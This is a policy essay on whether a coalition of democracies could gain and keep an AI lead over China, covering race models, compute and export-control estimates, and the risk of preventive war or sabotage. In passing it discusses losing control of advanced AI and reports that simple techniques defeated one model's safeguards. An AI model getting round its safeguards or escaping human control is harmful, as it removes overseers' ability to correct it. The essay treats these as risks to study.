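Biology offers a modest example of why common rules are useful. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He also reports that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. A competitor could save that money by dropping its filters, and Anthropic alone could not prevent it. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored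 companies could supply DNA as a service, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. A coalition could treat frontier AI the same way, though both measures require only common rules binding on every supplier, not a world government.

Bostrom's fuller remedy combines very effective policing with strong global governance. He offers no overall verdict on it, and warns that a world government could be a single point of failure. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, because states have carried out many of history's worst massacres inside their own borders. It also argues that dangerous inventions usually have antidotes, and that faster progress on all fronts would bring them sooner. For example, cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could reduce the threat from engineered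 diseases.

The antidote argument is reasonable for technology in general but weaker for biological attacks, the threat people worry about most. As Amodei points out, a pathogen spreads by itself, while a defence against it has to reach enormous numbers of people very quickly. This supports restricting the most dangerous biological uses of AI while defences catch up, which requires much less power than constant surveillance of everyone.

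### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei's plan for a coalition, which he called an "entente" in 2024, draws on several of these arguments. Democracies would secure their supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips. They would use the resulting lead to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and would offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them (the "carrot"). Eventually even their worst adversaries would find it better to accept the bargain than to keep competing. Amodei hoped that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the kind of dominance they had at the end of the Cold War. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark quotes the plan's central passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) before attacking it.

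By June 2026 he had filled in the terms. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), proposes that members:

- share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate their safety rules and cooperate against misuse;
- defend one another with AI and against adversaries' AI, including through joint production of drones and cyberdefences;
- reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home;
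- spread the economic benefits of AI and help one another with its effects on employment.

Like-minded democracies would join first. Other countries could follow if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. Each state would keep "full authority over its own affairs".

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modelled what individual countries can do to attract data centres and concluded that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. A coalition could pool its members' land, electricity, capital and supply chains, which is a practical reason to want one rather than just an American lead.

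The coalition plan's main safety benefit is buying time. Denying chips to the rival is meant to slow it down, which is the better way to gain a lead. The plan does less to reduce the number of racers, since American companies would still compete with one another. Amodei would address that competition through regulation. In the same essay, he calls for independent tests of the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for the government to have the power to block models that fail. He also wants strict security standards, but would not merge the projects into fewer sites.

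The promise that each member keeps full authority is the hardest part to reconcile with the argument for a single authority. If a member decided to release a model that the others considered dangerous, the others could refuse to sell that member more chips or perhaps expel it, but they could not overrule it. This limit matters when the member is the United States. In the previous section's terms, Amodei's coalition is a chip club with some common rules but no joint project.

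It also has opposing effects on enmity. Offering membership and shared benefits should make the coalition's victory less frightening, but military superiority and the stated aim to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes should make it more so. In the 2026 essay, membership requires rejecting AI-powered repression, a condition the Chinese Communist Party may regard as a threat to its rule. I suspect a Chinese leader reading the essay would find the threat of containment more believable than the offer of membership.

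### Would democracies use a lead better?

None of the four steps requires the coalition to be democratic, since a coalition of dictatorships could also pause, guard its model weights and ban bioweapons. The argument for preferring a coalition of democracies is about what the winner does afterwards.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they rely on soldiers, police officers and informers, who sometimes refuse to help. AI could remove that limit by operating weapons, reading everyone's communications and identifying dissenters before they organise. China worries him most because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democratic governments have courts, elections and legal limits on turning their armies and intelligence services against their own people,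 so he thinks they are more likely to use a lead in AI defensively.

He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors most likely to misuse it to seize power, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and ahead of AI companies. AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government could get around its normal safeguards, and he notes that some of those safeguards are already eroding. He would therefore ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and put fully autonomous weapons under much stricter oversight.

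An opinion piece in the magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's view of international relations as a contest between good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and argues that he is handing more power to an American military with a recent record of aggression. Amodei also has a financial stake, since his company sells AI to the US government and would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. That stake is a good reason to look for safeguards that don't depend on trusting the people who propose them, though it doesn't refute his argument.

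Even if democracies would be better stewards of advanced AI than China, their elections and courts protect their own citizens much more than they protect foreigners. Democracies could also still be bad stewards, in which case the sensible question is whether either side should have a decisive lead. If the only choice is which side gets that lead, Amodei's preference for democracies seems right to me, but his critics mostly deny that this is the only choice.

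### What if nobody can control the result?

Tegmark objects to the entente whoever leads it. He calls a race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. Both would lose, he argues, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He also expects the strategy to be self-defeating, because if the West tries to win, China will almost certainly try too, and both will cut corners.

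In their race model, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team which moves slowly enough can make its AI completely safe. If the best known precautions instead give only a 10% chance of success, the chance of disaster is at least 90% however large the lead. Even with enmity at its maximum, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for the coalition to take every known precaution. A larger lead would reduce the risk further only if the coalition used the time to discover better precautions.

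Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a less absolute case, based entirely on national self-interest. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assign, then adjust them. Only the order of the numbers matters. Tegmark gives no numbers, so the final column puts his claim in the same terms.

| Outcome for one side | Case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After also doubting that the winner would dominate | If nobody can control AGI |
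|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value they assign to a mutual race, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Controllable AI would remove only one of them. People could still misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, and societies could gradually hand over power to machines.

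Racing alone may be less valuable than it appears, because a slightly better AI may not let its owner dominate anyone, and a rival could steal the model or attack the data centre. An intelligence explosion might produce a larger lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no government would hold the advantage.

After these adjustments, a side gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, which is an improvement. But if the rival races, racing is still worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. Racing is therefore never worse than restraint on these numbers, so a cautious government that was unsure about its rival would still race, and the argument for restraint has to rest on something other than these values.

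Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, while agreements and deterrence can make it less likely to. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. In 2025, they denied that a race to AGI was under way, citing limited government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the many models that developers released openly. Their view now seems somewhat dated because governments have since joined chip clubs, although governments can compete over chips without an all-out race to AGI.

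Amodei disagrees with both of the critics' main premises. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he accepts that AI systems are unpredictable and that misalignment is a real danger, but not that it is inevitable, or that theory alone shows it to be probable. In his experience, models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from their training data and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly, as the classic argument supposes. He also thinks authoritarian states would keep developing AI if democracies stopped, because it is so valuable and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. He calls stopping or even substantially slowing the technology untenable, but thinks denying chips to autocracies would make room for a slight slowdown.

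The last column of the table supports him on one point. If only the rival races and nobody can control AGI, the country that held back still gets 0, so even someone who fully accepts Tegmark's premise needs a way to stop everyone else.

Tegmark proposes that the United States and China each adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as they do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that people can control, but could not build AGI until they had shown, with numbers, that they could control it. Once both countries had such standards, they would have a reason to press the rest of the world to adopt them. The two rivals would then also be a leading coalition, one that uses its power to prevent AGI until it is safe.

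So the case for an exclusive coalition is strongest if controlling advanced AI is difficult but achievable with an extra year or two of work. If control is easy, even a hurried developer might manage it, and the lead matters mainly for who ends up in charge. If control would take decades, the kind of lead over China that Amodei describes would be too short. Nobody knows which of these is true, and a coalition would have to act in ways that alarm its rivals before it found out.

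## Could a coalition gain a large enough lead, and keep it?

Most estimates from late 2026 put Chinese developers three to nine months behind American ones, so the United States does not have a lead of a year or two. Stricter export controls might extend the lead to more than a year, but only if theft and copying don't shrink it again. The leaders would also have to use the lead to slow down, which they have rarely done so far.

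### How far ahead American models are

The best-documented comparison is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

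The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared, so the size of any reported gap depends partly on the measurement date. The open-weight category also includes American models, the best of which, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lead has been small but persistent. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* forecast that China would probably match American models that year. But *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its estimates, still put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months that October and four months in the first part of 2026.

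The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill in October 2026. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, while two American models from April scored 162 and 165 and the best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), who report these scores in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some rest on only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

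The size of the measured lead depends heavily on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat the American models its developer, Z.ai, compared it with on one hacking benchmark. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private figure may be the better guide to general ability.

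### Released and unreleased models

All these figures compare models that companies have released. For a project that uses AI to do AI research, the relevant gap is between the models each side has in its own data centres, including unreleased ones, and that gap could be larger or smaller.

Suppose the public gap is three months. If the American company finished its model four months before releasing it, and the Chinese company held its model back for one month, the gap between the laboratories is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months. If the holding times were reversed, there would be no gap. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models. Both sides hold models back. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights.

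The public gap can therefore shrink just because American companies become more careful about releases, even if their real lead is unchanged. The public gap is still the right figure for judging misuse, because a criminal can download an open-weight model but cannot use one that a company keeps to itself. The private gap matters more for judging how long a coalition could pause its research without losing its lead, but nobody outside the laboratories can measure it well.

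### How much time a compute advantage buys

The main American advantage is in computing power, or compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Higher spending is a large part of the reason. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American technology companies plan to spend in a single year.

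Better algorithms let a rival do the same work with fewer chips. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth as much compute each year. If a leader has ten times its rival's compute and equally good algorithms, the rival can match the leader's present level after t years, where

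6^t = 10, which gives t = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years.

If the rival improves sixfold a year, a leader with a tenfold advantage could stop completely for about 1.3 years before the rival caught up. If the leader also keeps improving sixfold a year, the rival stays 1.3 years behind. If the leader slows to threefold a year, the rival gains a factor of two each year and catches up in about 3.3 years.

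A rival can also shorten the lead by adding chips. Bogaart and colleagues found that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the rival's total compute grew that fast on top of the sixfold gain from algorithms, the combined gain would be fifteenfold a year, and the rival would reach the leader's present level in about ten months.

AI that speeds up research could shorten or lengthen the lead. If both sides made a year's algorithmic progress every two months, the same tenfold advantage would be a lead of only about two and a half months. Safety work that depends on people, such as negotiating an agreement or building a secure data centre, would have to fit into that time. But if only the leader's research accelerated, so that its algorithms improved 36-fold a year while the rival's still improved sixfold, the leader's advantage would grow from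 tenfold to 60-fold in a year. The rival, still improving sixfold a year, would then be 2.3 years behind.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats this as the central disagreement in American policy. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think AI that can build its own successors could give the front-runner a decisive lead. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his allies see such AI as another step in ordinary development. Rhodium Group also estimated the ratio of compute in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms under different policies. The last column of the table below converts these ratios into time, using only the sixfold rate.

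| US controls | Year | China's own chip production | Compute ratio | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2027 | – | 7 | 13 months |
| Looser | 2030 | Expands successfully | 3 | 7 months |
| Looser | 2030 | Falls short | 5 | 11 months |
| Strict | 2027 | – | 12 | 17 months |
| Strict | 2030 | Expands successfully | 5 | 11 months |
| Strict | 2030 | Falls short | 17 | 19 months |

Each doubling of the ratio adds less than five months, so even very successful controls gain only a modest amount of time. The conversion also overstates the lead, since a ratio of seven implies 13 months and the measured lead is smaller.

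One reason is that individual projects, rather than whole countries, train models. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends its authors' forecast that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028, points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies. It put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. On these rough figures, a single project with all of China's 10% would have about two-thirds as much compute as Google. The other reason is that Chinese companies use American chips and models they are not supposed to have.

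### What leaks out

Export controls have limited what China can build. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, because the controls restrict the most important ways it could expand. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, use satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7% of the compute of the largest American one.

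But a lot of restricted hardware still reaches China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have got in, about five times the AI capacity that Cottier and Bye estimate for the Huawei site. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, which was legal because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

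In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals and added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion. The forecast predates the rule. How much the rule widens the lead will depend on enforcement. Rhodium Group expects a muddled compromise between strict and loose policy, partly because the US government fears Chinese retaliation.

Huang's side argues that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner. In Rhodium Group's figures, strict controls with a successful Chinese chip industry lead to the same ratio by 2030 as loose controls with an unsuccessful one. But controls would be self-defeating only if they caused that success, and Beijing was already investing heavily in its chip industry years before the controls began.

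Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a better one, is another way around the chip shortage. It lets a follower skip some of the expensive work of discovering what a good answer looks like. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs. How much these companies depend on distillation is disputed. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese progress comes entirely from distillation, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences. Moonshot attributes the previous version's gains to its own design. This evidence is suggestive, but the company could have collected outputs before the defences were strengthened.

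A coalition could stop distillation by keeping its best models private, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones. A rival could still steal a model's weights, which would immediately erase the coalition's lead in that model, although the side with more compute could then begin to pull ahead again. For this reason, China never fully catches up in the AI Futures Project's scenario, even though it steals both research secrets and finished models.

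Published research also spreads, and keeping it secret can harm safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he hopes competitors will adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. A coalition that classified all its research to protect its lead would lose some of that benefit, so it would need a way to publish methods for controlling AI without publishing methods for making it more capable.

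### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the most specific public argument that a larger lead is possible. It estimated that American models were then at least several months ahead, and argued that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted quickly.

In its first scenario, the United States cuts off China's access to computing power through smuggling and foreign data centres, tightens controls on chip-making equipment, and curbs distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American company makes a major advance, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI, and their lead attracts more allies and gives the United States leverage to get China to cooperate on safety.

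In the second scenario, the United States leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by putting AI into its economy and armed forces faster and by selling cheap systems abroad. Anthropic presents this as a dangerous failure, but the gap in model capability is close to the one Raschka measured in December 2026.

The first scenario rests on several assumptions:

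- Compute will remain the main limit on Chinese developers. Anthropic argues that better algorithms can't replace chips, because finding them takes many experiments, and each experiment needs compute.
- Chinese chipmakers will remain years behind even with strong state support.
- Governments can close most of the illicit routes, and Chinese companies depend on those routes enough for this to matter.
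- A China that is far behind will be more willing to discuss safety, and will not respond mainly by trying harder to catch up or to stop the leader.

The first two have reasonable support for the next few years. Rhodium Group's strict-control estimate for 2027 converts to a lead of 17 months, within Anthropic's range, although the same method overstates today's lead. The third is less certain because the new rules are only weeks old and nobody can say how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation. The fourth is the most doubtful. Anthropic says talks would go best from a position of strength, but a weaker party may fear that the stronger one will have no reason to keep its promises later.

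Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Moonshot charges half as much for its model as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so anything that weakens Moonshot helps Anthropic keep its customers. Epoch AI's independent estimates broadly agree with the paper's compute figures, but this conflict of interest is a reason for caution about its more convenient conclusions, such as the claim that exporting American AI would make the world safer.

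The argument also has a gap. Anthropic warns that close competition discourages companies from testing their models properly, which is also the point of the race model in the previous section. Yet in Anthropic's good scenario the lead keeps growing, whereas it would shrink if the leader were using it to slow down.

### Do leaders spend a lead on caution?

Many precautions take hardly any time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety tests in proposed American laws might cost a developer $25 million, for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train. That is a thousandth of the budget, though the post also cites people at AI companies who said complexity and staffing would be the larger burden. A company can run such tests without being a year ahead, but it needs a lead to hold back a model or not train the next one.

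Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company holding a model back. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to build complete cyberattacks made it too dangerous for general release, and gave it to trusted defenders first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Anthropic was analysing GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. Simple techniques defeated that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

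So a lead of a few months was useful but barely long enough, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. Epoch AI later had GLM-5.3 study Firefox fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos Preview but kept developing new models. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would go further and put off training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI, and it paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Smaller-scale research continued. No incident had forced the decision, so it is a fairly good test of whether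 a leading developer will give up time voluntarily.

The effect seems to have been tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured, but two to three days is only about 3% of it. It makes sense that the postponement is much shorter than the delay, since one company's delay doesn't stop its own smaller experiments or anyone else's training.

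Several American companies share the country's lead over China. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported that the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of one another on Epoch AI's general index. A company that used three months of the national lead to be careful would probably fall behind its American competitors long before it fell behind China. To address this, Amodei proposes legislation that would pace every American developer at once, along with speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.

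Such laws would solve the problem between American companies but not the one between countries. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that if the United States wants to slow down, it has to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. Without that restraint, every month of caution shortens a lead that is currently only a few months.

### Why merging projects might slow the leader

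Merging the leading American companies into one project could lengthen their lead and stop them racing one another. If three companies of equal size merged, the project would have three times the compute of any one of them, which is worth about seven months at a growth rate of sixfold a year.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons to doubt that the merger would produce such a gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams could produce fewer new ideas. Suppose these problems cut the project's algorithmic progress from sixfold to fourfold a year while China continued at sixfold. Falling behind by a factor of 1.5 each year would cancel the project's threefold gain in compute after about 2.7 years. A merger shortly before the most dangerous stage of development could still help, but one several years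 too early could leave the coalition with a smaller lead than if it had not merged.

China might respond by merging its own AI projects. It has more to gain from a merger than the United States does, because its compute is scarcer and its largest developers are further from having enough. It could also try to slow the American project directly.

A merger would remove some of the safety benefits of competition. Rival companies examine one another's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and compete for customers who want reliable systems. Forethought thinks regulation could restrain the worst of their racing without a merger, and that teams inside a single project might keep racing anyway. It concludes that a merger's overall effect on the race with China is unclear.

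A merged project might be less able to use any lead it had. Governments would need a strong reason to take over or combine some of the world's most valuable companies, and the most likely one is that China must not get there first. Forethought points out that this would make it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a larger lead. A president who had justified the project as a race would have to tell voters that it was pausing for six months because of a worrying test result, while China kept going.

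## Does seeking dominance make war or sabotage more likely?

A rival that is falling behind can try to stop the leader by sabotaging its data centres or starting a war. Plans for a leading coalition assume that the rival won't do this, or that it would fail. Political scientists' research on when states take such steps suggests that the coalition would be in most danger just before it became dominant.

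### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

War destroys things that both sides want, so both should prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it would get by fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) examines why they sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that states know things about their own strength that others don't, and have reasons to lie about them. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it after growing stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) explains war mainly by large, rapid shifts in power. The declining side would accept a fair settlement if it lasted, but it expects the rising side to demand a new one later, so it fights before it weakens further, which political scientists call preventive war.

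Here is an illustrative example. Suppose a rival holds 0.4 of everything at stake between itself and a coalition. Attacking now would stop the coalition's AI project and preserve the rival's 0.4, but the war would cost it 0.2, so attacking is worth 0.2. If the coalition became dominant, the rival would keep only 0.05. If the rival thinks the chance of this is p, waiting is worth

0.4(1 − p) + 0.05p = 0.4 − 0.35p.

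This falls below 0.2 once p exceeds 0.2/0.35, so the rival attacks when it thinks the coalition has more than about a 57% chance of becoming dominant.

If dominance is certain, waiting is worth 0.05 to the rival and attacking is still worth 0.2. The coalition would gladly promise the rival at least 0.2 to prevent a war, since it would keep the other 0.8 without a fight. But once it was dominant, nothing would force it to hand over more than 0.05. A more generous promise helps only if the rival finds it believable. For example, a promise of 0.3 is just enough if the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the coalition will keep it. War can therefore break out even if the coalition has no hostile plans, because it can't prove that it will never have them.

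The rival's threshold here is 0.35, which is what it would lose by attacking divided by what it would lose if dominated. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Rival attacks once it puts the chance of dominance above |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| War costs 0.3, because the coalition's members would all fight | 86% |
| War costs 0.15, because the two sides no longer trade much | 43% |
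| The attack has only an 80% chance of stopping the project | 71% |
| Domination would leave the rival 0.15 | 80% |
| The rival uses sabotage, which costs it only 0.05 | 14% |
| War costs more than 0.35 | Never |

A rival decides whether to go to war based on its own estimate of the chance of dominance, which may be wrong. If the true chance is 30% but the rival believes it is 60%, it starts a war that it would have avoided had it known the true chance. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could contribute to that mistake.

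Secrecy can protect a project if the rival never suspects anything, but it makes a suspicious rival treat harmless projects like dangerous ones. Suppose a hidden site is either an ordinary project with a 10% chance of leading to dominance or a crash programme with a 90% chance, and the rival thinks a crash programme is 60% likely. The rival then estimates a 58% chance that the site will lead to dominance, so it attacks. An inspection would have prevented this war if the project was ordinary, but would have confirmed the rival's fears if it was a crash programme.

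The rival is more likely to attack now if it will soon lose the opportunity. Suppose it puts the chance of dominance at 60%, and could learn the truth within a year and still attack afterwards. Waiting is then worth 0.28, compared with 0.2 for attacking at once, so it waits. But if the opportunity to attack will disappear before it learns anything, attacking is worth 0.2 and doing nothing 0.19, so it attacks. An intelligence explosion would shorten the time it has to attack, and so would a coalition announcing that it was about to move its computers underground.

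The coalition could try to solve the problem by giving the rival something in advance that can't be taken back, such as a copy of the model, but it would then give up its lead. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments. The rival would need such a commitment before the coalition became dominant, and would have to trust an AI that the coalition had probably built.

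### The reasons for racing are also reasons to attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence. It starts from two assumptions made by people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. It then considers what a Chinese or Russian government would do if it believed the same.

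Such a government would expect the American project to destroy its own ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It might decide that a limited strike, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, was less dangerous than letting the project finish. It would have to strike early, because a finished superintelligence would leave it no way to fight back.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war or sabotage, and they find a problem with each. Its rivals might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be nobody to race against. It might hide the project, but the data centres, electricity use and movements of researchers would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win the race itself. The race would then be so close that the United States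 would have no spare time to work on safety, and gaining that time was the main reason for wanting a lead.

The rival also has more reason to use force if its spies can't steal the project's research to help it keep up. Guarding a single site well, which is one of the main safety arguments for a joint project, could therefore replace a risk of theft with a risk of attack.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI development in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict, but this is weak evidence because players risk nothing by starting a simulated war. Their argument from shared assumptions is much stronger, though it applies only to people who hold those assumptions. A policy of keeping a general US technological advantage without racing to superintelligence gives China less reason to attack, and Katzke and Futerman treat it separately.

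A coalition might aim for a lead long enough to let it pause for safety work but too small to threaten anyone's survival. However, an intelligence explosion could turn that lead into one that does threaten a rival's survival, and the rival would have to decide what to do before it knew whether that would happen.

### How much trust would restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer mutual restraint if they took these dangers seriously. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. They illustrate it with the following payoffs for one state.

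| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(In the original table, the column player's payoff has to come first for the numbers to match this description. In the usual order, holding back would be best whatever the rival did.)

If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is better when q is above 1/9 (about 11%), so even quite weak evidence that the rival was complying would be enough. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that winning a race alone is worth only 2, which makes it almost as bad as a mutual race. If winning alone were worth 9, each side would need to be more than 50% confident in the other.

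In another of their examples, the United States needs much more confidence that China will hold back before it does so itself. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman reply that racing also risks war and the collapse of democracy at home. If those dangers raised the total risk of racing to 40%, for instance, the United States would need to be only 60% sure of China's restraint to hold back.

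So the disagreement is largely about how bad winning would be. People who expect victory to be safe will want near certainty about China's behaviour, while people who expect it to be disastrous can accept much less certainty.

Public promises would do little to build confidence, because no penalty for breaking them could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Katzke and Futerman rely more on verification, which lets each side see that the other is complying. They accept that inspections can reveal military secrets, but think very large training projects are distinct enough from ordinary AI to check without exposing much else. They warn that verification would be harder if developers could train superintelligence on scattered or much smaller computer systems.

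### Would a nuclear-armed state take the risk?

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are less sure that a rival would attack. States have fought preventive wars when they feared an opponent was about to gain a decisive advantage, but superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to many policymakers. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and missile strikes would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless from the outside. In the worked example's terms, the cost of war may be above 0.35, in which case attacking is not worthwhile however afraid the rival is.

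They don't find this fully reassuring. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do the same if it had clear evidence that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman also warn that an attacker may believe it can keep the war limited. A conventional or cyber strike is more tempting than a nuclear one because it seems less likely to provoke full retaliation.

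A race could also cause a war that nobody planned as a preventive one. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this might happen:

- Faster, more automated weapons leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker state that is losing ground might even automate its nuclear launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.
- AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so both sides could overestimate their chances and refuse to back down. One of them might already have had its systems hacked without knowing it.
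- Even an unfounded fear of a disarming first strike could make a state quick to shoot.
- China claims Taiwan, so competition over the chips made there raises the stakes in a dispute that could already lead to war.

AI might also make peace easier by helping to monitor arms control agreements and reducing some of the errors of judgement that lead to wars. But these benefits depend on governments cooperating or trusting the technology, which they are less likely to do in a race.

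Besides war, they warn that the United States might lose the race it started and that everyone might lose control of AI. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". If that is right, China's present estimate of the danger may be low, and American talk of dominance could raise it. Donald Trump, for example, has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

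### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no state bids for dominance because each expects its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds.

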